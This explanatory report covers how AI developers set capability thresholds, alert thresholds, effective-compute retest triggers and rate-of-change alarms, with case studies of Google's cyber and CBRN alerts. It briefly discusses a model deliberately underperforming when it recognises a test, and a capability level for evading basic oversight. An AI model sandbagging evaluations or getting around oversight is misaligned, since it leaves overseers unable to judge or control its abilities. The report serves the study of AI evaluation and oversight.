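# Alert thresholds, effective-compute triggers and rate-of-change alarms for AI capability

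## Capability thresholds and the need for warning before them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests for a few dangers, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless stronger safeguards are in place.

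In 2023, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company policies built on such tests. By the time of its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published one, and nine used capability thresholds. Regulators have since taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act commit to defining risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

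### A threshold for biological weapons

The usual example is a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind gave the reasoning in its first safety framework, which METR excerpted in an earlier edition of its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Many biological agents that could do great damage are out of reach for non-experts, who don't know how harmful they could be or how to acquire and misuse them. A language model that filled those gaps would let more people attempt an attack. A model that can only repeat a textbook adds little, because that information is already available.

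Companies word the threshold differently. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. OpenAI's version covers meaningful help to a novice beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google DeepMind's name for a threshold tied to severe harm. A model reaches this CCL when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to raise the expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. None of these definitions contains a test score, so someone has to judge which results amount to significant help, and careful people could disagree.

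The evidence is also indirect, because evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a pathogen. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory-biology questions. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind described a similar trial by OpenAI. Two groups planned a biological attack on paper, one with access to a language model, and biologists judged the plan from the group with the model slightly better. Such a result is relevant to the threshold but falls far short of measuring it.

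Developers tie safeguards to a threshold because safeguards have drawbacks. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) acknowledged that strong protections may slow innovation and reduce access to useful capabilities. A company that sets a threshold early decides when the protections are worth these drawbacks without a finished product and a launch date to defend. Some protections govern how the model is used. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Others guard the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief could remove any safeguards trained into them. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey also set conditions for holding back a release if the protections are not ready.

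### The gap between tests

A full capability assessment takes weeks of expert work, and developers run one at intervals rather than continuously, so a threshold may not be enough by itself. Microsoft repeats even its lighter screening tests only every six months or so. Google runs a full assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety.

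Testing more often can lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic (2026) records in the public log of changes to its policy that it finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days past the three-month limit because staff were still improving their methods. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". That change is reasonable, but it doubles the time between evaluations.

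Capability keeps growing in the meantime. Phuong reported that scores on most of Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests rose by about 20% between two Gemini models released two or three months apart. A model's capability also grows after training, as engineers find better prompts, connect it to new tools or fine-tune it further. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model.

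Safeguards take time to build. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list, under seventeen headings, of the security controls it planned for its next protection standard. They range from an inventory of all software in use to fake model weights used as bait for intruders. Many of the measures were already in place, but the company did not activate the standard until 2025.

More recently, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called this a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model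 to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable systems.

A developer wants lead time, which is the time between a warning and the moment a model reaches the threshold. Dragan and colleagues built this into Google DeepMind's approach from the start by promising to test often enough to have notice before a model reaches a threshold. The notice needed depends on how often the developer tests and how long it takes to build safeguards. Suppose a company tests every six months and needs four months (a figure invented for this example) to put stronger protections in place. If its models passed the warning point the day after a test, the company would find out six months later and have its safeguards ready four months after that. To be safe, it would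 have to place the warning point ten months of progress below the threshold.

Holding back a model's release shortens the time in which customers can misuse it. It does much less to prevent theft, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them.

### How a reading goes wrong

All of this assumes that the tests show what a model can do. That depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Phuong's team found that a few weeks of deliberate work on elicitation raised scores by roughly another 30%, more than the gain between the two Gemini generations.

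Anthropic had the same problem. It admitted in its log that some of its 2024 evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts, but it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team explained more precisely, in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that the under-elicitation was significant but the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have carried them across. The same omissions would have been dangerous close to a threshold. Reporting only that a model is "below the threshold" therefore leaves out the distance needed to judge how much such errors matter.

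Tests can also be too easy. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them or shows a limit. A model that scores 98% might be slightly better than last year's or enormously better, and you can't tell which from the score. Phuong described Google DeepMind's hacking challenges as having plenty of easy tasks but lacking very difficult ones. Success on an easy test can be an early sign that a model deserves closer attention. Once every new model succeeds, though, the test no longer helps identify which models need that attention, and the developer has to find harder tests or rely on judgement.

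A warning system can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm while the model is still far from the threshold, or it can miss an alarm, so that the model reaches the threshold without warning. False alarms cost money and cause delays, and if they happen often, people stop taking alarms seriously. A developer who lowers the warning point will miss fewer real crossings but raise more false alarms, and for a given quality of test, no setting avoids both.

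It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that in 2025 the company applied its stricter protections to a new model without being certain that the model posed a severe bioweapon risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained that the company could not rule the risk out. If the model was harmless, this was a false alarm, and a fairly minor mistake compared with leaving a dangerous model under weaker protections. But with the safeguards running, the absence of an attack is very little evidence of whether the model needed them.

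### Level, distance and speed

A car driving towards a wall illustrates the difference between level, distance and speed. The car's position on the road is its level, and the stretch of road left before the wall is its distance. The time left depends on speed as well as position. At 200 metres from the wall, a car travelling at 10 metres a second has 20 seconds left, while one travelling at 20 metres a second has 10.

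An AI model's level is what an evaluation measures, such as the share of tasks the model completes. Its distance from a capability threshold, or headroom, is the gap between that level and the threshold. To measure this gap, someone must first say which test score corresponds to the threshold, which is uncertain when the threshold is helping a novice with a biological weapon. Measuring how fast capability is changing requires at least two comparable results taken at known times. A saturated test is of little use for measuring distance or speed.

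Developers have built warnings on these quantities in different ways:

- An alert threshold, as Google DeepMind uses it, is a result set below a capability threshold, which signals that a model may cross the threshold before the next full assessment.
- An effective-compute trigger, such as the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, obliges the developer to retest once performance has risen by as much as a set multiplication of training compute would have raised it.
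- A rate-of-change alarm responds to how fast capability is growing, whatever its present level, and Anthropic's 2026 policy contains one for a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

An alert threshold is set below the capability threshold to give warning before a model reaches it. A rate-of-change alarm goes off when capability is rising too quickly. An effective-compute trigger is a rule that a model must be evaluated again whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount since the last evaluation. By itself, the trigger shows neither how long that growth took nor how far the model is from the capability threshold.

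A model's capability level and a company's rate of progress can lead to different conclusions about whether a threshold has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for accelerated AI research, though with some uncertainty. In a stock-market filing the next day, it announced that it had met that threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. A reader who saw only the system card would not have learned that the company considered itself to have met the threshold.

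Whoever sets an alert threshold must already assume some speed of capability growth in order to decide how far below the dangerous level to put it. Reporting the speed and the remaining headroom as well may therefore not add any warning. The extra figures are useful if the speed has changed since the threshold was set, or if nobody outside the company knows what speed it assumed.

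## Alert thresholds set below the dangerous level

Google DeepMind has used alert thresholds since May 2024 to flag models that may reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next full assessment, and it has revised their design three times. It originally set a numerical gap between the alert threshold and the CCL, but now relies largely on expert judgement.

### The sixfold buffer of 2024

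In version 1.0 of its framework, Google planned a set of early warning evaluations meant to show that a model is nearing a CCL. The evaluations would have a "pass" condition, and Google wanted to be confident that a model would meet it before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. Effective compute expresses performance gains as an amount of training compute, and Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The fine-tuning limit covered improvements made after training.

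This gap is the safety buffer. Google also aimed to repeat the tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute, so the buffer was as wide as the interval between tests. On that schedule, a model can't get from below the alert threshold to the CCL without a test in between. Suppose a model would reach the CCL at 600 units of effective compute (an invented figure), which puts the alert threshold at 100 units. A model tested at 99 units sets off no alert, but Google tests again no later than 594 units, where the alert goes off just before the model reaches the CCL.

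But the buffer does not guarantee time to act, since the developer in the example hears the alarm with only 1% of growth left before the dangerous level. If building safeguards takes as long as a doubling of effective compute, the buffer has to be twelvefold (six for the interval, times two for the safeguards), and the alert threshold drops to 50 units.

If a model reached the alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google planned to pause further development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a CCL unprotected. A pause can make up for a late warning as long as the company is willing to accept the delay. Anthropic had its own sixfold buffer in this period and later abandoned it.

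### From a number to a judgement

Google introduced the term "alert threshold" in version 2.0, in February 2025, and dropped both figures. It intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that looked like an exceptional jump. It also reserved the right to test more often, or to adjust the alert threshold, if progress was so fast that the safety buffer no longer seemed adequate. Every later version has kept that clause, but Google has not named a rate of progress at which it would act.

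In version 3.0, released in September 2025, Google said it might base the alerts for its AI research thresholds on what it knew about its own progress in speeding up that research, instead of on test scores. With weapons or hacking, outsiders may try harder than the company's testers did to draw out a model's abilities, so the tests have to be conservative. With AI research, Google doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does, so its own experience is good evidence.

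In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google extended this to every CCL. An alert threshold may now draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and other information. In the glossary, Google describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than CCLs. That sounds like a much smaller gap than a sixfold increase in effective compute, although the wording may just be loose.

An outsider can't check whether the gap is wide enough, because the testing interval is no longer fixed either. Google now assesses models when it releases or materially improves them, so the gap has to cover any progress made between assessments. Releases can come close together. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public. Four weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026)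 announced a new strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* and advertised its cybersecurity abilities as state of the art.

There is a fair case for dropping the fixed multiple of compute. It is only useful if someone can say how much compute separates a given test result from the ability to help build a weapon, and nobody can reliably estimate that. Experts who probe a model can also notice things that don't show up in any score.

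*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research institute GovAI, welcomes the new version overall but objects that outside parties can still do little to hold Google accountable. Google promises to involve external experts "as needed" without saying when that is or what they would see.

### What Google does when a model reaches an alert

Under version 3.1, an alert sets off a sequence of decisions:

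1. Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with internal and external experts if it thinks they are needed.
2. It decides whether the model has reached the CCL. If the evidence can't rule this out, the company applies protections accordingly.
3. It draws up a response plan. In most cases the plan consists of protections against theft of the model's weights and against misuse, such as safety training, monitoring of use and action against abusive accounts.
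4. If the risks are acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL, the plan may include a revised alert threshold.

The last step is new in version 3.1. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google responded to an alert from a model still far from the CCL by adding further assessments. Revising the alert threshold solves a problem, because an alert that goes off far too early will go off again for every later model and stop being informative. But moving the alert closer to the CCL also shrinks the buffer, and the company makes that decision just after the alert has gone off.

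Version 3.1 also lacks the explicit promise to put work on hold that Google made in versions 1.0 and 2.0. The company now releases a model that has reached a misuse CCL only once an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This has much the same effect on releases as the earlier promise, but less effect on development, which may continue if Google judges its security adequate.

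In the same version, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for risks that are significant but not yet severe. In a note added that April to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that the new levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. TCLs and alert thresholds both give an earlier signal than a CCL, but an alert threshold is a forecast that a model may soon reach a CCL, while a TCL marks a degree of harm that calls for its own protections. Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so a model can reach a TCL without setting off an alert first.

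There are two TCLs so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and differs from the matching CCL only in the harm that would follow, which is "significant" instead of "severe". A model on its way to the CCL should reach this TCL first, so the TCL would be a useful extra warning if the two levels could be distinguished. But the GovAI analysis points out that Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

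The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness, the ability to get around basic oversight and to use facts about the setting in which the model runs. The CCLs in the same risk domain cover accelerating or automating AI research, so a model could reach either the TCL or a CCL first. Google took the TCL's definition almost word for word from Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which it had previously classed as an exploratory CCL.

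### The cybersecurity alert

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model to reach Google's alert threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks. At the time, a model reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself if it could cut the cost of such attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google put protections in place and began testing more often. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company had not yet published a model card, the document in which developers report a model's abilities and safety tests.

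The main test is a set of hacking challenges in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company helped build them around four skills that real attackers need, such as reconnaissance and staying undetected. Google grades the challenges by the human skill they require, and the hardest twelve are at the level of an experienced professional. The model gets many attempts at each challenge and needs to succeed only once. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reports that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 built for harder reasoning, solved four of the twelve. It still met the alert threshold that 2.5 Pro had reached.

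Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the twelve challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In two of the eleven, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved these challenges properly, and counted both as solved.

Google had expected the test to become too easy for its models and had already commissioned thirteen harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. In one of these, a model might have to explore a network, exploit a weakness, map what lies behind it and then break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the thirteen from start to finish. Google concluded from this evidence that the model was above the alert threshold and below the CCL, and it kept its protections running.

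Google reports these scores and its verdicts, but not the score that triggers the alert. If the August 2025 alert was based on the twelve hard challenges, the threshold was at most four, because Deep Think met it with a score of four. Outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro's score of eleven was far above the threshold or whether Google had raised the threshold in between.

The measured scores also shifted, from four hard challenges that Google credited to Deep Think in August to six for the Gemini 2.5 models in November. Extra attempts may explain some of the increase, because Google gave Deep Think 50 tries at each hard challenge and used up to 200 in the later tests. It had also changed the full set, which grew from 48 challenges to 50. A shift of two in twelve is large when the alert threshold may be four or lower.

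In the part of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card that ConductAtlas reproduces, Google reported that this next model had also reached the alert threshold without offering the degree of help that defines the CCL. The alert had now been on for several models in a row. The first time, it prompted protections and more frequent tests, as intended. After that, it was on whether a model solved four, six or eleven hard challenges, and testers had to use results from the harder set to tell those models apart.

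### The weapons alert

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but the alert provided no visible lead time because Google could not rule out that the model had already reached the CCL.

The main reasons for the alert were an expert assessment and Deep Think's general ability. The model scored higher than earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice tests, but Google treats such questions as covering knowledge that is necessary for an attack and far from sufficient. The company therefore asked eight internal and seven external experts to work through specific attack scenarios with the model and estimate how much more likely a motivated attacker with few resources would be to succeed, and how much time the model would save. Their estimates of the starting odds of success varied, but they agreed that the model gave substantial help with some stages of an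 attack compared with searching the web.

Google released the model on 1 August 2025 with protections designed for a model at the CCL. It trained the model to withhold dangerous answers, monitored use in two stages (automated screening, then human review) and hired testers to try to get round the safeguards. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed the argument that these measures were enough. The security of the model's weights already met the level Google recommended for this CCL.

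After further analysis, Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. Gupta (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, calls for carefully distinguishing preliminary screening signals from confirmed determinations of risk. With Deep Think, Google had the signal months before it announced the determination. It could release the model in the meantime only because it had protections ready.

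In version 3.0 of the framework, Google redefined the CCL. The old definition was based on a substantial increase in a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one is based on the additional harm expected in a set of reference scenarios, which Google considers closer to real-world risk. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it clearly beat Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning and scored about the same on troubleshooting virology experiments. Google kept the protections in place as a precaution, but anyone who followed only the alerts from August to November would have seen a warning disappear while the measured ability held steady or rose.

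By late 2026 Google was assessing its models against both kinds of level. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN weapons and for loss of control.

### Proxy tests at other companies

Other developers also put an easier or cheaper test ahead of the full assessment. Anthropic's 2024 policy set a checkpoint, below its thresholds for automated AI research, for models that could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't finish a day's programming is unlikely to replace a researcher, whose job includes that and much more. Anthropic aimed to have its stricter security standard in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

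Microsoft uses a round of benchmark tests, which it calls a leading-indicator assessment, to identify which models need a deeper evaluation. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose a single public benchmark, LiveCodeBench, which is a collection of programming problems. It promised to set up a full system of dangerous-capability tests once one of its models scored above 50%.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models lag behind the best, generalizes this approach. The developer picks cheap benchmarks of general ability and of each dangerous skill, and sets a deliberately low score for each. If a model reaches any of these scores, the full set of evaluations and protections takes effect. The developer also forecasts when that will happen and warns its chief executive and an outside auditor in advance.

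Benchmark triggers become outdated quickly. METR's template lists 48.8% on LiveCodeBench for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on problems from the spring of 2024, so a trigger at 50% was just above a leading model's score. About a year later, on a newer set of problems, Google measured 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.6% for Deep Think. This matters little for a company behind the frontier, because the trigger only has to show when its models have caught up with ones that others have already examined. A company at the frontier has no such models to compare with, so it needs a test that remains hard enough as its own models improve.

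METR also asks developers to publish two scores for each dangerous ability. The first is the score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the ability. The second is its best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. Anyone could then see how much uncertainty the developer acknowledges and how much of the gap a new model has closed. Publishing both scores would make Google's verdicts on its cybersecurity tests easier to interpret.

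### Whether models always pass the easier test first

All of these designs rely on a model passing the easier test before it becomes dangerous. METR's template recommends that evaluators choose tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous ability, so that an AI that can't do the task very likely lacks that ability too. For an alert threshold, the gap between the easier test and the danger must also be wide enough for at least one round of testing to fall inside it.

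Google's results support the first half only as an average. Deep Think solved 6 of 8 easy challenges (75%), 17 of 28 medium ones (61%) and 4 of 12 hard ones (33%), so its success rate fell with difficulty, as expected. But it failed two easy challenges, which are at the level of a college student, while solving four hard ones that would test an experienced professional. Because difficulty for people only roughly predicts what a model will manage first, an alert based on a score over dozens of tasks is much safer than one based on one or two.

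A model can also become dangerous before it reaches the alert threshold if a person supplies the step it can't do. Google acknowledged in the Deep Think card that its tests of unaided hacking could not rule out the CCL for helping human attackers, because the model might greatly help with parts of an attack that the tests don't cover. For example, a model that can't break into a server by itself may still save a skilled intruder weeks of work.

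A similar weakness affects the alert for AI research. Google tests its models on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take people several hours. It reasons that these tasks are a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model with low scores is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. That is plausible for a model that replaces researchers, but less convincing for one that helps them with the work RE-Bench leaves out, such as routine coding or monitoring training runs. Google also looks at its own rate of progress, which is a good safeguard against missing this kind of speedup.

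Even when a model reaches the alert threshold before the dangerous level, the gap between them may be too small. Deep Think probably passed the easier biology tests before the hard ones in some sense, but Google found it at the alert threshold and possibly at the CCL in a single assessment. The model is part of the Gemini 2.5 family and gets much of its strength from following several lines of reasoning in parallel when it answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, it scored 34.8% against 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google measured the 2024 buffer in training compute and months of fine-tuning, and neither unit obviously captures a gain from extra computation at the time of use. Google caught this jump because its rules called for a full evaluation of any model that looked exceptional.

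The way Google scores its newer hacking challenges could also hide an approaching jump in capability. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the thirteen, which shows that it could not complete a whole attack, but not how far it got. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has four stages, and that a model has the same chance of success at each stage and gets 50 attempts at the whole attack. If it succeeds at each stage one time in five, it has an 8% chance of completing the attack at least once. If it succeeds two times in five, the chance is 73%. A modest improvement at each stage could therefore take the score from almost no challenges solved to most of them solved between two assessments. Counting completed stages would reveal that improvement much earlier.

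An easy test gives no protection if a model has the capability but fails anyway. METR's template therefore counts a failure only after elicitation as thorough as a malicious user with the weights might attempt. This deals with weak testing, but it works less well against a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which would make both the alert and the full assessment miss the capability. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility in its CBRN weapons assessment.

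Nobody has yet been able to check a CBRN alert threshold against the event it is meant to predict. The closest test so far is a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories in which novices attempted laboratory work related to a biological threat. Some had access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the internet. Google used the preliminary results as part of its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro does not give such people dangerous help. These trials can show whether written tests exaggerate how much a model helps someone at a laboratory bench, but measuring how far an alert threshold lies below the CCL would require a trial with a model that has reached the CCL.

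## Effective compute and how it is estimated

Google's original safety buffer and the retesting rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy both measured progress in effective compute. In that policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as the performance gain the developer would get by training the baseline model with K times as much compute. A new model that performs as well as the baseline would with ten times the compute therefore has ten times the baseline's effective compute, even if the developer used only three times as much compute and got the rest of the gain from better methods.

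Developers need a unit like this because test scores have no common scale. As Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ten extra points on a maths test may represent a very different amount of progress from ten on a general-knowledge quiz. These researchers converted gains on different tests into the extra training compute that would have produced them, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

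Some recent work uses "effective compute" differently. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), it means the amount of AI research that a stock of chips can do by running finished models.

### Scaling laws

The conversion works because performance improves with training compute in a regular way. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. When researchers train models of one design at increasing sizes, the loss on unseen text falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law:

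L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never perfectly predictable. Researchers fit E, A and α to their data. The higher α is, the faster the loss falls as compute grows.

A developer can spend a given amount of compute on a larger model or on more training text, and the baseline curve should reflect the best mix of the two. Otherwise the baseline is too weak and later models look more efficient than they are. Influential advice from 2020 put too little of the budget into text, and a 2022 study corrected it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models, assuming developers had been following the old advice.

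### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. The developer trains a baseline family of several sizes with one method and fits the curve. It finds that E is 1.70 and α is 0.1, and that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 2.20, which is 0.50 above the minimum.
2. It trains a new model with better methods and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. On the same unseen text, this model has a loss of 2.10, or 0.40 above the minimum.
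3. It works out how much compute the baseline method would need to reach 2.10. The answer is 10^24 × (0.50 ÷ 0.40)^(1/0.1), or about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
4. It divides this by the compute of the original model. Effective compute has grown 9.3-fold. Physical compute grew threefold, so better methods contributed a factor of about 3.1.

The result is very sensitive to α, so a small error in fitting the curve can cause a large error in effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues list published values of α from 0.092 to 0.154 for models trained on different data. With the same two losses, the lowest value would give an 11-fold increase in effective compute and the highest a 4.3-fold increase.

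Outsiders rarely have a family of models trained in the same way, so they work from released models. Some track how the minimum compute needed to reach a given score falls over time. Others fit a statistical model relating compute, scores and release dates.

### How fast compute, algorithms and data are improving

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which comes from better algorithms and better data.

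Physical compute is the easiest part to estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar is rising 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives about the same growth rate.

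Physical compute alone is a poor guide to capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had scaled up post-training, the stage after pretraining, on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. The start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic used around half the compute of GPT-3, a model from 2020, so a rule that counted only FLOP would have ranked the new model below GPT-3.

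Estimates of efficiency differ much more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess for all software improvements in training combined. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and tracks the models with the most efficient training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers the fall in compute needed to match a level a model has already reached. The experiments in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* separate the effect of data from that of the rest of the training method.

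| Source | What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Algorithms and data, including post-training | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the most efficient training | 9× (3–40×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16–60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithms alone, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Data alone, 2019–2025, small models | 1.51× |
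| Dwarkesh Podcast | Model design and training method alone, 2019–2025, small models | 1.24× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, but the evidence is also weak. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that compute and software improved together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a gain. Earlier work by Epoch AI's researchers assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. That assumption is plainly false, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that it could make their estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

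The podcast's experiment is the clearest attempt to separate the effects of algorithms and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose one public training method and one public dataset, trained small models using combinations of these methods and datasets, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But the largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and the team suspects that data quality matters less for large models because they have more capacity to handle poor text.

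The gains also overlap. If the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiplied, the newest method and newest data together would be 44 times as efficient as the oldest pair, but they were only about 15 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues found the same overlap in a set of changes to model design and training. Together the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with 21.7-fold if their effects had multiplied.

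Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Physical compute already includes most of that growth, because training on more text takes more computation, so treating it as an efficiency gain would count it twice. Improvements in data quality do count as efficiency gains. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) add a term for data quality to the scaling law, after experiments in which training data was deliberately corrupted by different amounts. A developer could use a measure like theirs to estimate how much of an improvement came from cleaner text.

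*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately cautious estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, from better hardware (1.5×), more investment (2.5×) and better algorithms (3×). Combining fivefold annual growth in physical compute with Epoch AI's best guess for software progress gives fiftyfold a year. Effective compute would quadruple in about seven months at the slower rate and in a little over four months at the faster rate.

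### Different tasks give different answers

Estimates of effective compute depend heavily on the test used. Davidson and colleagues examined Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small Minerva model beat a PaLM model trained with 67 times as much compute. On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, a larger Minerva model did slightly worse than a PaLM model trained with nine times as much compute. The same fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 67-fold on MATH but less than ninefold on GSM8k.

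The estimated contribution of algorithms also depends on the pass mark. Older methods can reach a low pass mark with a little more compute, so better algorithms appear to contribute little. With a high pass mark, older methods would need impossible amounts of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains for image recognition.

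Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. This is better than using general text, but the choice of weights can determine whether a model must be retested. Suppose a model's effective compute has grown 20-fold on coding and twofold on biology, and the developer averages them on a logarithmic scale. Equal weights give a 6.3-fold increase, while giving biology 80% of the weight gives a 3.2-fold increase. A developer that retests after a fourfold increase would have to test the model in the first case but not in the second. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

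### Gains made after training

Anthropic's definition applies to a pretrained model, before the developer has fine-tuned it or given it tools. The company said in 2025 that it had no good metric for those later improvements, so it measured them in months.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains for post-training enhancements by comparing enhanced models with larger ones that lacked the enhancement. They covered tools, prompts, better fine-tuning data, ways of choosing among several answers, and scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting a job among several copies. Most enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

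Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat a model with 20 times its training compute on tests of facts and arithmetic. Asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as at least nine times the training compute would, and it required no extra training. The team that made these estimates took its data from other papers and put little trust in any single figure. For instance, the step-by-step estimate was too high because the larger model in the comparison was trained on too little text for its size.

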